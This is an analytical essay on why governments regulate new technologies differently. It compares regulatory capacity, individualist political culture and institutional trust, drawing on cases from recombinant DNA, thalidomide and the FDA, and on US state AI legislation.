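# Political culture, regulatory capacity and trust in the governance of new technologies

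## What needs explaining, and the three proposed causes

Governments, and sometimes the makers of a new technology, decide how fast it may develop and under what rules. In July 1974 a committee of biologists put off some of their own gene-splicing experiments because they worried about hazards that nobody had yet demonstrated, and they asked colleagues throughout the world to do the same. In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, under which the companies would check their own safety controls and bring in outside auditors. Both steps were voluntary, but the biologists paused experiments, while the companies did not promise to pause any work. On the day the accord was signed, President Donald Trump said that he would "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'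 AI development*).

Governments also reach different decisions about the same product. In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows give more milk, but Europe banned it. The US was stricter about blood donors who might carry the human form of mad cow disease. The FDA turned away people who had spent six months in Britain, while France declined to. Wiener and Rogers (2002) collected these and many similar pairs in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*. The most common explanations for these differences are what regulators are able to do, how individualist the political culture is, and whom the public trusts.

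### Kinds of decision

An *oversight regime* is a standing set of rules for one technology, with a body that applies them and consequences for breaking them. The United States had one for recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) from 1976. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines, an advisory committee helped researchers follow them, and the NIH could withhold money from projects that did not comply, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The 2026 AI accord falls short of this. Trump called it "morally binding", and its enforcement was unclear on the day of the signing, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

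A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt or slowing of work on a technology by its makers or a government, whether or not anyone announces it. In the early 1970s, for example, the biochemist Paul Berg held off further work with his own recombinant molecules after a colleague raised the danger to laboratory staff. A *moratorium* is a formally declared pause, usually with a stated scope and term. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) declared one by listing two types of experiment for scientists everywhere to defer. In a *de facto moratorium*, the authorities halt a technology by withholding approvals rather than by formal declaration. The European Union did this to new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although it still had a law for approving them.

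A *ban*, such as Europe's on rBST, forbids a technology or some use of it indefinitely. A *phase-out*, such as the United States' removal of lead from gasoline, ends the use of a technology on a schedule.

A pause also needs an *exit condition*, the date, finding or new rule that should end it. Berg and colleagues said their deferral should last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods for keeping the molecules from spreading. They did not set a date or say who would decide whether either condition had been met.

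The distinctions matter because a cause may affect one kind of decision but not another. A ministry with a tiny staff can refuse approvals or announce a ban, but it cannot run an oversight regime, which needs people to inspect laboratories and read applications.

### Measuring precaution

*Precaution* means acting early and strictly against a risk that is still uncertain. Wiener and Rogers treat it as a matter of degree. A rule is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect relative to when people expect the risk to appear, and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source.

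Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, turned this idea into a score. They took 100 risks and asked, for every year from 1970 through 2004, which side of the Atlantic had the stricter rules. A year in which Europe was stricter scored +1, a year in which the United States was stricter scored −1, and a tie or an undecidable case scored 0. The score of a risk is the average over the 35 years:

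score = (s₁₉₇₀ + s₁₉₇₁ + … + s₂₀₀₄) / 35

The score already accounts for how early each side acted. If Europe restricts a chemical at the start of 1980 and the United States adopts the identical rule at the start of 1990, Europe scores +1 for each of those ten years and the other 25 years are ties. The overall score is 10/35, or about 0.29, even though the two rules have been the same since 1990. Two researchers scored each risk separately and then settled their differences. They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3, so that less certain judgments would count for less.

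The score has limitations, most of which Hammitt and colleagues point out. It counts a slightly stricter rule the same as a far stricter one. They found no information on regulation for 12 of the 100 risks and scored these as ties. They also dated rules by enactment and did not look at compliance, so the score measures *stringency*, or how much the rules demand on paper, and a country with severe statutes but no inspectors would look very cautious.

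Pauses barely register on such a scale. A moratorium that begins and ends within one calendar year may not show up, and a de facto moratorium changes no rule that a coder could date. The biologists' halt of 1974 would not count at all, because no government ordered it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If regulators had complete evidence about a new technology, culture and trust would explain less of how they govern it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard account of why they lack that evidence. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

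His example was the automobile. In 1908 changing the design or use of cars would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded fuel. The harms are now well known, but other technologies have developed around the car, so changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge thought that trying to improve forecasting was futile. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility, and to keep several options open. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that this advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answers the dilemma by arguing that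 prediction is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

One answer to the dilemma is to pause a technology while it is still easy to control, so that people can learn more about it. This can work when laboratory research can provide the knowledge they need, such as whether an altered bacterium will survive. A pause would have helped little with cars, because smog appeared only once millions of people were driving.

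### Three causes and their rivals

While the facts cannot settle a decision, something else has to, and each of the three proposed causes is a candidate.

*Regulatory capacity* is a regulator's ability to know, decide, inspect and enforce, which depends on its expertise, information, legal powers, money and independence. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, splits Collingridge's problem into conditions for knowledge and conditions for control, and capacity affects both. A capable regulator learns of harms sooner and can still change an industry once it is established. One would therefore expect countries with capable regulators to license and supervise technologies that other countries must either ban or leave alone.

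*Political culture* means widely shared beliefs about what government is for and what it may ask of people. In an *individualist* political culture, private choice is the default and government must justify restricting it. When nobody can yet prove that a technology is harmful, that default favors its makers, so we would expect restrictions to come late or be voluntary. The picture of bold Americans and anxious Europeans is a crude version of this idea. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) rejects any explanation from a fixed national culture, because the relative strictness of the United States and Europe has varied over time and from one risk to the next. The political scientist David Vogel, whose account of the two continents the paper otherwise disputes, agrees on this point. A culture that changes, or that affects some technologies more than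 others, remains a possible cause.

*Institutional trust* is confidence that a particular body, such as a regulator, a government or a company, will act competently and honestly. It differs from *social trust*, the belief that one can trust most people, and from *trustworthiness*, which is whether a body deserves that confidence. Few people can judge a gene-splicing experiment, so they judge whoever vouches for it. Wiener and Rogers consider whether Europeans stopped believing assurances about genetically modified food after watching officials mishandle mad cow disease. That seems plausible, but they add that distrust does not appear to explain why the United States was so strict about mad cow disease.

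Several rival causes could produce the same decisions, the most obvious being interest groups. Green parties win seats in European parliaments through proportional representation, while the American electoral system keeps small parties out, and European opponents of rBST worried about small farms as well as cows. Accidents could also matter. The contamination of blood supplies with HIV in the 1980s may have made the FDA quick to act against the next disease that blood might carry, but France, which had the most dramatic HIV cases, imposed no comparable restriction on donors.

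International competition gives a government a reason to hold back from regulating, whatever its political culture. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the 2026 accord, Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place".

Another possible explanation is that governments were weighing different drawbacks. The FDA's first restriction on blood donors would have shrunk the American donor pool by about 2%, whereas an equally strict British rule would have excluded Britain's own population. Wiener and Rogers are not persuaded that this explains the wider pattern, because neither American nor European governments published analysis that would show such weighing.

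The technology's own features may matter as much as anything about the country. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power and civil aviation are easier to control than their complexity suggests, because the danger lies in a limited number of facilities or in highly standardized designs, and technically competent organizations run them. Research is even easier to control, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers know one another. Control is hardest where a single name covers many different activities, and the article includes artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms in this group. If this is right, part of the contrast between 1974 and 2026 has nothing to do with trust or culture, because a few laboratories can postpone two types of experiment much more easily than an industry can postpone "AI".

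### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even when simplified to yes-or-no variables, capacity, individualism and trust have eight possible combinations. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher needs two cases that match in capacity and individualism but differ in trust. There are four such comparisons for trust and four for each of the other two causes. A dozen cases would average one and a half per combination, and because most of the well-studied ones come from rich democracies with fairly capable regulators, some combinations have none. Adding interest groups, accidents, competition and the technology's features as yes-or-no causes raises the number of combinations to 128.

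The cases are also not independent. Wiener and colleagues describe American and European regulators borrowing each other's methods, so when two countries have the same rule, one may have copied it from the other. Comparing two technologies within one country helps because the culture stays roughly the same, but the technologies differ, and the agencies in charge may differ too.

Famous cases also make a poor sample, because people write about the technologies that caused a fight. Vogel studied prominent cases and concluded that after about 1990 Europe had replaced the United States as the stricter regulator. To test this, Hammitt and colleagues pooled 403 published lists of risks, reduced nearly 12,000 entries to 2,878 distinct risks, and drew their 100 at random. The United States and Europe fully swapped positions as the stricter regulator on only five of the 100. Vogel objected that some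 risks matter far more than others. Wiener and colleagues answered that the United States has been more precautionary since 1990 about tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either study.

The random sample is the better guide to regulation in general, though it is also biased, since it draws on English-language, mostly academic sources and far more of its entries concerned the United States than Europe. It is less useful for studying pauses, which are so rare that a random hundred risks might include hardly any. Researchers therefore have to search for pauses deliberately, and they can correct for the bias this introduces by searching just as hard for similar technologies that nobody paused.

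Each cause can also be an effect. The National Library of Medicine credits the biologists' caution in the 1970s with doing much to calm public concern about recombinant DNA, so in that case trust followed oversight. Regulatory capacity grew out of the same decision, since Berg and colleagues had used their appeal to ask the NIH for an advisory committee. Culture probably changes more slowly, but people who grow up with a licensing system may come to see licensing as something governments naturally do. Wiener and colleagues count the order of cause and effect among the tests of a sound case study, and that test is hard to meet for trust. A survey that finds distrust of regulators after a ban cannot show that distrust caused the ban, and nobody ran a survey before many of the older decisions.

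## Regulatory capacity: what a regulator must be able to do

Regulatory capacity has several parts. Expertise lets officials judge whether a firm's safety data support its claims. Officials also need access to those data, through reporting duties, inspections or the regulator's own research. Legal authority lets them demand evidence and refuse or withdraw a product. Staff and money determine how many firms they can check and how soon. Sanctions, such as fines or exclusion from the market, give firms a reason to comply. *Agency autonomy* is a regulator's freedom to decide against the wishes of politicians and of the firms it oversees.

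A regulator can be good at some tasks and poor at others. *Capacity in regulation* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) distinguishes the capacities to analyze trends, organize regulatory processes (delivery), monitor firms and enforce rules (oversight), and coordinate with other bodies.

The political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman use fewer parts but specify how they combine. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, treat capacity as a product:

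capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning authority

Coherence means that one body is clearly in charge, so rival agencies do not compete to set policy. The parts of capacity multiply, so an agency that entirely lacks one of them, such as the power to punish or an understanding of the product, has no capacity.

Bach and Newman also infer that doing fairly well on everything can beat excelling at one or two things. Suppose regulator A scores 5 for expertise, 5 for coherence and 6 for authority, while regulator B scores 8, 8 and 2. B has the higher total (18 against 16), but A has the larger product (150 against 128). This inference is weaker, because expertise has no natural scale. If we add two points to every score, B has the larger product (400 against 392). It is safer to conclude only that no part can entirely replace another.

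### How much autonomy?

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) distinguishes a bureaucracy's autonomy from its capacity, by which he means its resources and the professionalism of its staff. Officials have more autonomy when politicians give them fewer and more general instructions. He argues that Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could become profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve little-used rural routes.

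Fukuyama expects the quality of government to rise and then fall as officials gain autonomy. Officials with no autonomy must follow detailed rules even where the rules make no sense. Officials with complete autonomy choose their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, because well-trained professionals use discretion well, whereas incompetent or corrupt officials need strict rules. This is why development agencies have advised poor countries to limit officials' discretion, although Fukuyama thinks the United States should expand it.

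His measure of autonomy concerns freedom from politicians. A technology regulator also needs freedom from industry, because the firms know most about their products and may later hire its officials. Even an expert, well-funded agency can therefore undergo *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. A regulator needs some autonomy to decide anything, but giving a weak agency more autonomy may make matters worse.

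### One statute, two regulators

Suppose two countries pass the same law requiring firms to submit any new device for a safety review before selling it. A proper review takes one person 40 working days, and each country receives 300 applications a year. One regulator has ten staff and the other has a thousand, and everyone works 220 days a year.

The small regulator has 2,200 working days, enough to review 55 of the 300 applications. What happens to the other 245 depends on the statute. If an application takes effect unless the regulator objects by a deadline, those devices go on sale unexamined. If silence counts as refusal, they wait, and the country has a de facto moratorium that no politician voted for. The large regulator needs only 12,000 of its 220,000 working days to review all 300 applications, and can spend the rest inspecting factories and investigating injuries.

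The two countries' rules are equally stringent because they are identical on paper. Real regulators with similar statutory powers also perform rather differently, as Lodge and Mennicken note. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers using public records could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence, but a count of requirements would still have overstated how much oversight anyone could confirm.

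Political will is harder to tell apart from capacity, since the second country may have hired a thousand people because its politicians cared more. Capacity is what a government could do if it wanted to. Fukuyama gives the example of the United States, which collected far more tax in the two world wars than in peacetime. Its lower peacetime taxes therefore reflect a choice about the size of government, not an inability to collect more. For the ten-person regulator, the equivalent question is how long it would take to expand. Even if the legislature multiplied its budget in one vote, training experienced reviewers would take years.

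General state strength also differs from regulatory capacity, because a strong state can have a weak regulator. Fukuyama cites research that measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately, since a national average would have hidden the excellent ones. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) describes similar variation in the United States between drugs and cosmetics. The United States dominated international drug regulation for decades, and its drug regulator, the FDA, even inspects foreign factories that supply American patients. For most cosmetics, the country relied on an industry-run scheme. Europe had binding lists of permitted and forbidden cosmetic ingredients, and other countries followed it. The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations essentially copied the European rules in 2003, and China banned many of the same substances in 2007.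 The United States had the same wealth and political culture in both sectors.

Market size is a common explanation for a regulator's influence abroad, since foreign firms obey the rules of any market they need. Bach and Newman (2007) argue that domestic regulatory capacity explains Europe's growing influence over data privacy and financial markets, which size alone cannot. The figures in their 2005 paper support this argument for finance. Between 1983 and 1991, American stock markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size. Yet this was when American regulators began to export their rules, led by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a powerful agency that polices the stock markets. Europe gained influence around 2000, while the ratio stayed close to two and a half. Bach and Newman still think that a large market matters, because exclusion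 from a small one is no great threat. Their evidence concerns whether foreigners take a regulator seriously, which is different from whether it makes good decisions.

### The FDA and thalidomide

The best-known test of the FDA's capacity was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for nausea. A 1938 law required American manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

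In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety evidence incomplete and told the company so before the 60-day review deadline, so Merrell had to resubmit and the 60 days started again. This happened repeatedly. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that reported nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She asked Merrell about it and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, but they did not overrule her. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborn babies, and Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

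Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused it. She had the expertise to see the gaps in the evidence, the legal authority to reject an incomplete application, and enough autonomy to keep rejecting it. But the law gave the FDA little control over drugs that companies handed out for testing. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, and some of their patients had babies with the defects.

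In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe and gave the FDA more control over trials. A drug could no longer go on sale until the agency had actively approved it, so a shortage of reviewers would now delay drugs instead of letting them through.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the standard history of the FDA's drug regulation, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power. He told the Harvard Gazette that the public believes the agency has kept people safe and generally gets things right (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010). Politicians take a risk when they overrule such an agency and can expect approval when they give it more authority.

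In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter divided the FDA's power into three kinds. Its directive power lets it order companies to do things, such as meet manufacturing requirements. Its gatekeeping power comes from its ability to veto new drugs, and a firm that expects a refusal may drop a drug before the agency decides. Its conceptual power is its influence over how people think about medicines and their testing, including the division of trials into phases.

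Carpenter thinks that reputation also constrains the FDA, making it cautious in some circumstances and more accommodating in others, as with some drugs for HIV and cancer. The agency firmly controlled which drugs entered the market but had much less power over them afterward. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA had approved. Carpenter recounts in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006) that congressional auditors then suggested giving the agency more authority to make companies study drugs already on the market.

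Carpenter's critics accept much of the history but dispute what it shows about regulators. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* presents the same events as officials entrenching and extending their own power. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the scholarship but finds the book less useful on what motivates regulators. A friendlier law review article, *Regulating by Repute*, presents the book as a challenge to the view that capture and incompetence doom all regulation. One agency that worked well for decades refutes the strongest form of that view, but it is little evidence of how often agencies work well.

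The FDA also shows that an individualist country can have a strong regulator. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, Carpenter asks how an agency in a country opposed to big government became so trusted and powerful. Disasters are part of the answer. The 1938 law followed about a hundred deaths from a poisonous liquid medicine, and the 1962 law followed thalidomide. The case also makes capacity and trust harder to separate, because public confidence in the FDA became one source of its ability to act.

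### Can oversight work without capacity?

The argument that it cannot has five steps:

1. Oversight is effective only if it makes firms act more safely than they otherwise would.
2. Some firms profit from breaking a safety rule, and they will obey only if they expect to lose more by breaking it.
3. They will expect to lose more only if somebody is able to discover the violation and punish it.
4. Discovery takes expertise, information and staff, while punishment takes legal authority and enough autonomy to use it.
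5. Without these parts of capacity, then, oversight does not change what those firms do.

Some arithmetic shows why harsh penalties cannot make up for a lack of inspectors. Let *G* be what a firm gains from a violation, *p* the probability that the regulator discovers it, and *F* the fine. A firm that cares only about money obeys when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a firm can gain $1 million by breaking a rule and the fine is $10 million. If the regulator discovers half of all violations, the expected loss is $5 million and the firm obeys. If a tiny regulator discovers only one in 200, the expected loss is $50,000 and the firm breaks the rule. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter the firm, which may be more than it can pay. Bach and Newman apply the same reasoning to foreign governments and firms, which yield to a regulator only if its threat of discovery and enforcement is credible.

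The second step is the easiest to dispute, because people often comply without any threat. The biologists of 1974 postponed their experiments even though no regulator could have punished them. Firms may also fear lawsuits or the loss of customers. The argument therefore applies only to those who would otherwise break the rule, though one such firm may be enough to cause a disaster.

A single government agency does not need to have all the necessary capacity. Lodge and Mennicken describe regulation as the work of many public and private bodies, so an outside auditor could supply expertise that a ministry lacks. How much capacity a government needs also depends on the rule. Officials need little expertise to enforce a ban on building nuclear power plants, because nobody can build one in secret. Lodge and Mennicken discuss "low capacity" devices, such as long-term contracts that leave officials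 no discretion. They find these too inflexible when circumstances change, which is a serious drawback when the technology is new.

A more damaging objection is that governments often create or enlarge a regulator after they have decided to regulate, so capacity may be an effect of the decision it is supposed to explain. The American, British and EU bodies that test or oversee *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are only a few years old. Politicians can also reorganize or remove capacity, as Congress did when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

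Bach and Newman argue that policymakers facing a new problem usually have to work with institutions that predate it, because building new ones takes time. Their 2005 paper gives an American example: the New Deal of the 1930s relied on an independent civil service that reformers had established decades earlier. The FDA already had a qualified reviewer and the power to refuse an application before anyone knew of thalidomide's dangers, and its success then helped persuade Congress to give it more power. The NIH likewise already had scientific staff and control over grants when it issued its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1976.

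The objection therefore weakens the claim that capacity explains why governments adopt oversight, but it does less harm to the claim that capacity affects whether oversight works once adopted. It also means that researchers should measure capacity before the decision they want to explain, because otherwise they may count inspectors whom the law funded.

### Which American states legislate on AI

The American states offer a larger sample than any set of famous cases. They share a federal government and much of their political culture, but differ in wealth, party control and the resources of their legislatures. Political scientists measure those resources as *legislative professionalism*, which is higher where lawmakers have better pay, more staff and longer sessions.

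Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared legislative professionalism with the number of AI bills in 43 states during the 2023 and 2024 sessions. Highly professional legislatures such as those of California, New York and Massachusetts produced many bills, while North Dakota, 42nd in professionalism, produced one. But Virginia ranked 33rd in professionalism and fifth in bills, and Texas ranked 24th in professionalism and seventh in bills. Langehennig did not control for other differences between states, and party control could explain the pattern, since Democrats ran six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans only two.

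*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) did control for them. The researchers collected 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They used logistic regression to estimate how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with income, unemployment, inflation, education, party control, professionalism and other factors. They ran a similar analysis of which states introduced bills.

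Professionalism had no statistically significant relationship with introducing AI bills. States were less likely to introduce or adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that lawmakers did not want to appear indifferent to jobs. Larger state economies and unified Democratic control were associated with more adoption, but only at the looser 10% significance level.

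These results are fragile. Twenty-seven enactments are few for a model with about fifteen explanatory variables. The inflation variable is the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it cannot explain why one state acted and another did not. Its apparent effect may reflect something else that changed from year to year. The study period also ended before most of the legislation was passed. By the count Gaikwad and colleagues cite, states had passed 131 AI laws by 2024.

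In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gathered 385 bills from all 50 states. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Their conditions were the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and the way the state votes. They date the bills from January 2023 to October 2025 in one place but elsewhere say they come from the 2025 session.

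Activity tended to be high in states with a younger population and a Democratic-leaning electorate, or with high income and a Democratic governor. It tended to be low in states with a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the resources to act, while others have the resources but do not want to act for ideological reasons.

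The distinction is useful, but five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, so many combinations have only one of the 50 states or none. The coding also looks unreliable in places. Virginia is an example of a state with a Republican governor in one result and a Democratic governor in another.

The two larger studies disagree about the role of politics. Parinandi and colleagues found no relationship between a legislature's ideology and its introduction of AI bills, whereas Denford and colleagues found that party was central. This may be partly because AI became more partisan between the two studies. Parinandi and colleagues had already found that party-line voting was growing faster on AI than on other subjects, and that Republican legislators were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for AI bills that protected consumers.

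None of the three studies measured regulatory capacity. Professionalism describes a legislature's ability to write laws, and income per head describes how much a state could spend, but neither shows whether the state has anyone who can inspect an AI system. Bills are also a poor measure of oversight, because many promote the industry or set up a study committee. The studies examined which states take an interest in AI, but did not test whether capable regulators oversee it better.

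### Fewer incidents or fewer reports?

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, comes closer to measuring results by asking whether countries with more capable administrations have fewer publicly known AI failures. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which compiles failures from news reports and other public sources, lists any incident for a country in a given year. Niu measures capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores how far a government has moved its services online, from 0 to 1.

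The main model compares each country with itself over time:

probability of a listed incident = country effect + *b* × (previous year's online services score) + yearly trend

Niu estimates *b* at −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations. An increase of 0.1 in the score is associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability that the database lists any incident. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A logistic version is significant at the 5% level, but it must exclude countries whose outcome never changed, which leaves 48 observations from six countries.

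The number of listed incidents is the number of actual incidents multiplied by the share that become public. A country with 100 incidents, 5% of which become public, has five on the list, and so does a country with 50 incidents, 10% of which become public. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish a safer administration from one whose incidents do not become public.

Niu favors the second interpretation and offers two reasons. One is that the online services score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu takes this to mean that digital administration keeps failures from becoming public but doesn't make them smaller. However, Niu describes this result as applying only where an incident had become public. The model uses all 80 observations, which must include years with no listed incident.

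The other reason is a pair of scandals. In Australia, an automated system called Robodebt sent welfare recipients debt notices and left them to prove that the debts were wrong. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards led to systematic errors in childcare benefits. Both governments scored very high on digital administration, yet in both countries the harm built up for a long time with little public attention. These cases show that a capable administration can hide its failures, perhaps without meaning to, but not how often this happens, since researchers can study only the failures that eventually came out.

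The measure of capacity is a problem for both interpretations. In Lodge and Mennicken's terms, online services reflect the capacity to deliver, while finding AI failures takes the capacity to oversee. A government can have an excellent website for paying taxes but no one who inspects AI systems. Many AI failures also happen in private companies, and it is unclear why better government websites would prevent or conceal those.

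Real oversight capacity might well increase the number of known incidents, at least at first, because inspectors and mandatory reporting uncover failures. A count of public incidents is therefore a poor way to judge a regulator. In a better test, independent auditors would check a random sample of automated decisions in each country and compare the error rates with the public record. If more capable administrations had lower error rates, they would be safer. If their error rates were the same but fewer of their errors became public, Niu's suspicion would be right.

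## Individualist political culture: four definitions and the evidence for its effects

A government may choose not to regulate a technology even when it can. People often attribute this choice to individualism, especially when the US government makes it. But researchers use "individualism" in at least four ways, and none of their measures captures exactly the presumption against restriction that defines an individualist political culture.

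### Four meanings of individualism

In *American Federalism: A View from the States* (1966), the political scientist Daniel Elazar sorted the American states by what their people expect of government. UCF's textbook chapter *State Political Culture* describes his three types. In a *moralistic* culture, people see government as a way to improve society and expect officials to propose new programs even when nobody demands them. In an *individualistic* culture, politics works like a marketplace where voters want particular services, politicians want votes and jobs, and new policies pass when enough people ask for them. In a *traditionalistic* culture, elites run the government to preserve the existing social order. Elazar traced the moralistic type to the Puritans who spread west from New England, the individualistic type to the other English and German settlers who moved through the middle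 of the country, and the traditionalistic type to the slaveholding South.

His individualism concerns why people take part in politics more than how much government they will accept. An individualistic state may regulate heavily if regulation wins votes.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted to know why people fear some dangers and ignore others. Their scheme has two dimensions. *Group* is how strongly people belong to a community that sets itself apart from outsiders, and *grid* is how far rules and ranks limit what they may do. Together these give four ways of life:

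| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| **Low grid** | Individualism: markets and competition | Egalitarianism: close-knit groups of equals |
| **High grid** | Fatalism: isolated people with little control | Hierarchy: everyone has a rank and a role |

People in each way of life tend to notice the dangers that seem to justify their own social arrangements. In *Risk and culture*, Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) argued that the evidence did not justify Americans' worries about the environment, which they said came from cultural bias and the political aims of environmentalists. These claims are separate, because explaining why people fear pollution does not show that it is harmless.

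The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared whole countries. He surveyed IBM employees around the world in the late 1960s and early 1970s and gave each country an individualism score, on a scale that now runs from 0 to 100. He defined an individualist country as one where "the ties between individuals are loose" and people look after themselves and their immediate families. In a collectivist country, an extended family or similar group protects its members in exchange for loyalty. The United States has the highest individualism score, 91.

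Hofstede was contrasting the individual with the clan, and his definition has little to do with the state. Pitlik and Rode (2016), in *Individualistic Values, Institutional Trust, and Interventionist Attitudes*, point to Scandinavia, where people hold strongly individualist values but form powerful unions and associations. They join by choice, so they are still individualists by Hofstede's definition.

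Other researchers infer individualism from survey answers or from history. Pitlik and Rode use two survey measures. People count as *self-directed* if they think children should learn independence and do not pick obedience as an important quality. They count as believers in *self-determination* if they feel in control of their lives and think that hard work brings success. In *Frontier Culture*, Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) measured how long each American county lay on the frontier of settlement between 1790 and 1890. They were testing historian Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 claim that the frontier had made Americans individualists.

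### Where does California belong?

Elazar classed California as moralistic. Hofstede scored countries, so his measure covers California only as part of the United States, which he ranked as the most individualist country. Douglas and Wildavsky's scheme would not give the state a single label, since a startup founder in Palo Alto may be an individualist and an environmental campaigner in Berkeley an egalitarian. A frontier measure would vary by county, because San Francisco became a city within a few years of the gold discovery of 1848, while some inland areas stayed thinly settled for decades.

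If California passes a strict law on AI companies, a researcher could call it the expected result of a moralistic culture under one definition, or a surprising exception to an individualist culture under another. Choosing the definition after seeing the law would therefore let the researcher explain almost any outcome.

Elazar's types also poorly predict which states consider AI legislation. California, New York and Texas all had many AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but California is moralistic, New York individualistic and Texas traditionalistic.

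Even measures from the same survey can rank countries differently. When Pitlik and Rode averaged the answers by country, self-direction and self-determination had a correlation of 0.00, so a country's rank on one does not help predict its rank on the other. Western Europe was high on self-direction but fairly low on self-determination. East Asia and the Pacific was among the highest regions on both, although Hofstede gave China and South Korea some of his lower scores for individualism. A regional average can hide large differences between countries, but it seems unlikely that all these researchers were measuring the same thing.

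### From culture to policy

The argument that individualism leads to weaker regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies differ in how individualist they are, and the differences last.
2. Individualists see restrictions on private activity as a threat, so they discount evidence of risks that would justify restrictions.
3. Voters and officials carry these views into policy.
4. Individualist societies therefore restrict new technologies later and less strictly than other societies do.

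The premises need different kinds of evidence, and most studies bear on only one of them.

### Do cultural differences last?

The best evidence that differences in individualism between countries persist comes from an index that Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn built to update Hofstede's scores. They used the World Values Surveys, which are opinion surveys conducted in many countries, from 1981 to 2008. Davis and Williamson (2018) report in *Open Borders for Business* that the new index has a correlation of 0.78 with the original. Countries became more individualist over time, but the differences between them stayed roughly constant.

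The two indexes agree well but far from completely. Their correlation is 0.78, so they share about 61% of their variation. High scorers on the new index include the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands, whereas Hofstede's top three were the United States, Australia and Britain.

Within the United States, Bazzi and colleagues found that counties with a longer frontier history were more individualist in the 19th century and still are. Their residents today are also more opposed to redistribution. The researchers found evidence both that individualists were more likely to move to the frontier and that life there made people more individualist. The paper drew a hostile response from historians on social media, and *On the Frontier Thesis*, a Broadstreet blog post about the dispute, also describes Turner's thesis as outdated. Turner paid little attention to the Native Americans who already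 lived on the frontier, but a statistical link between a county's past and its present attitudes does not depend on his account.

Elazar's map is more outdated. He based it on the routes of European settlers, but most recent immigrants have come from Latin America and Asia, and Americans now move between states in all directions. The map also assigns Atlanta the same culture as rural Georgia.

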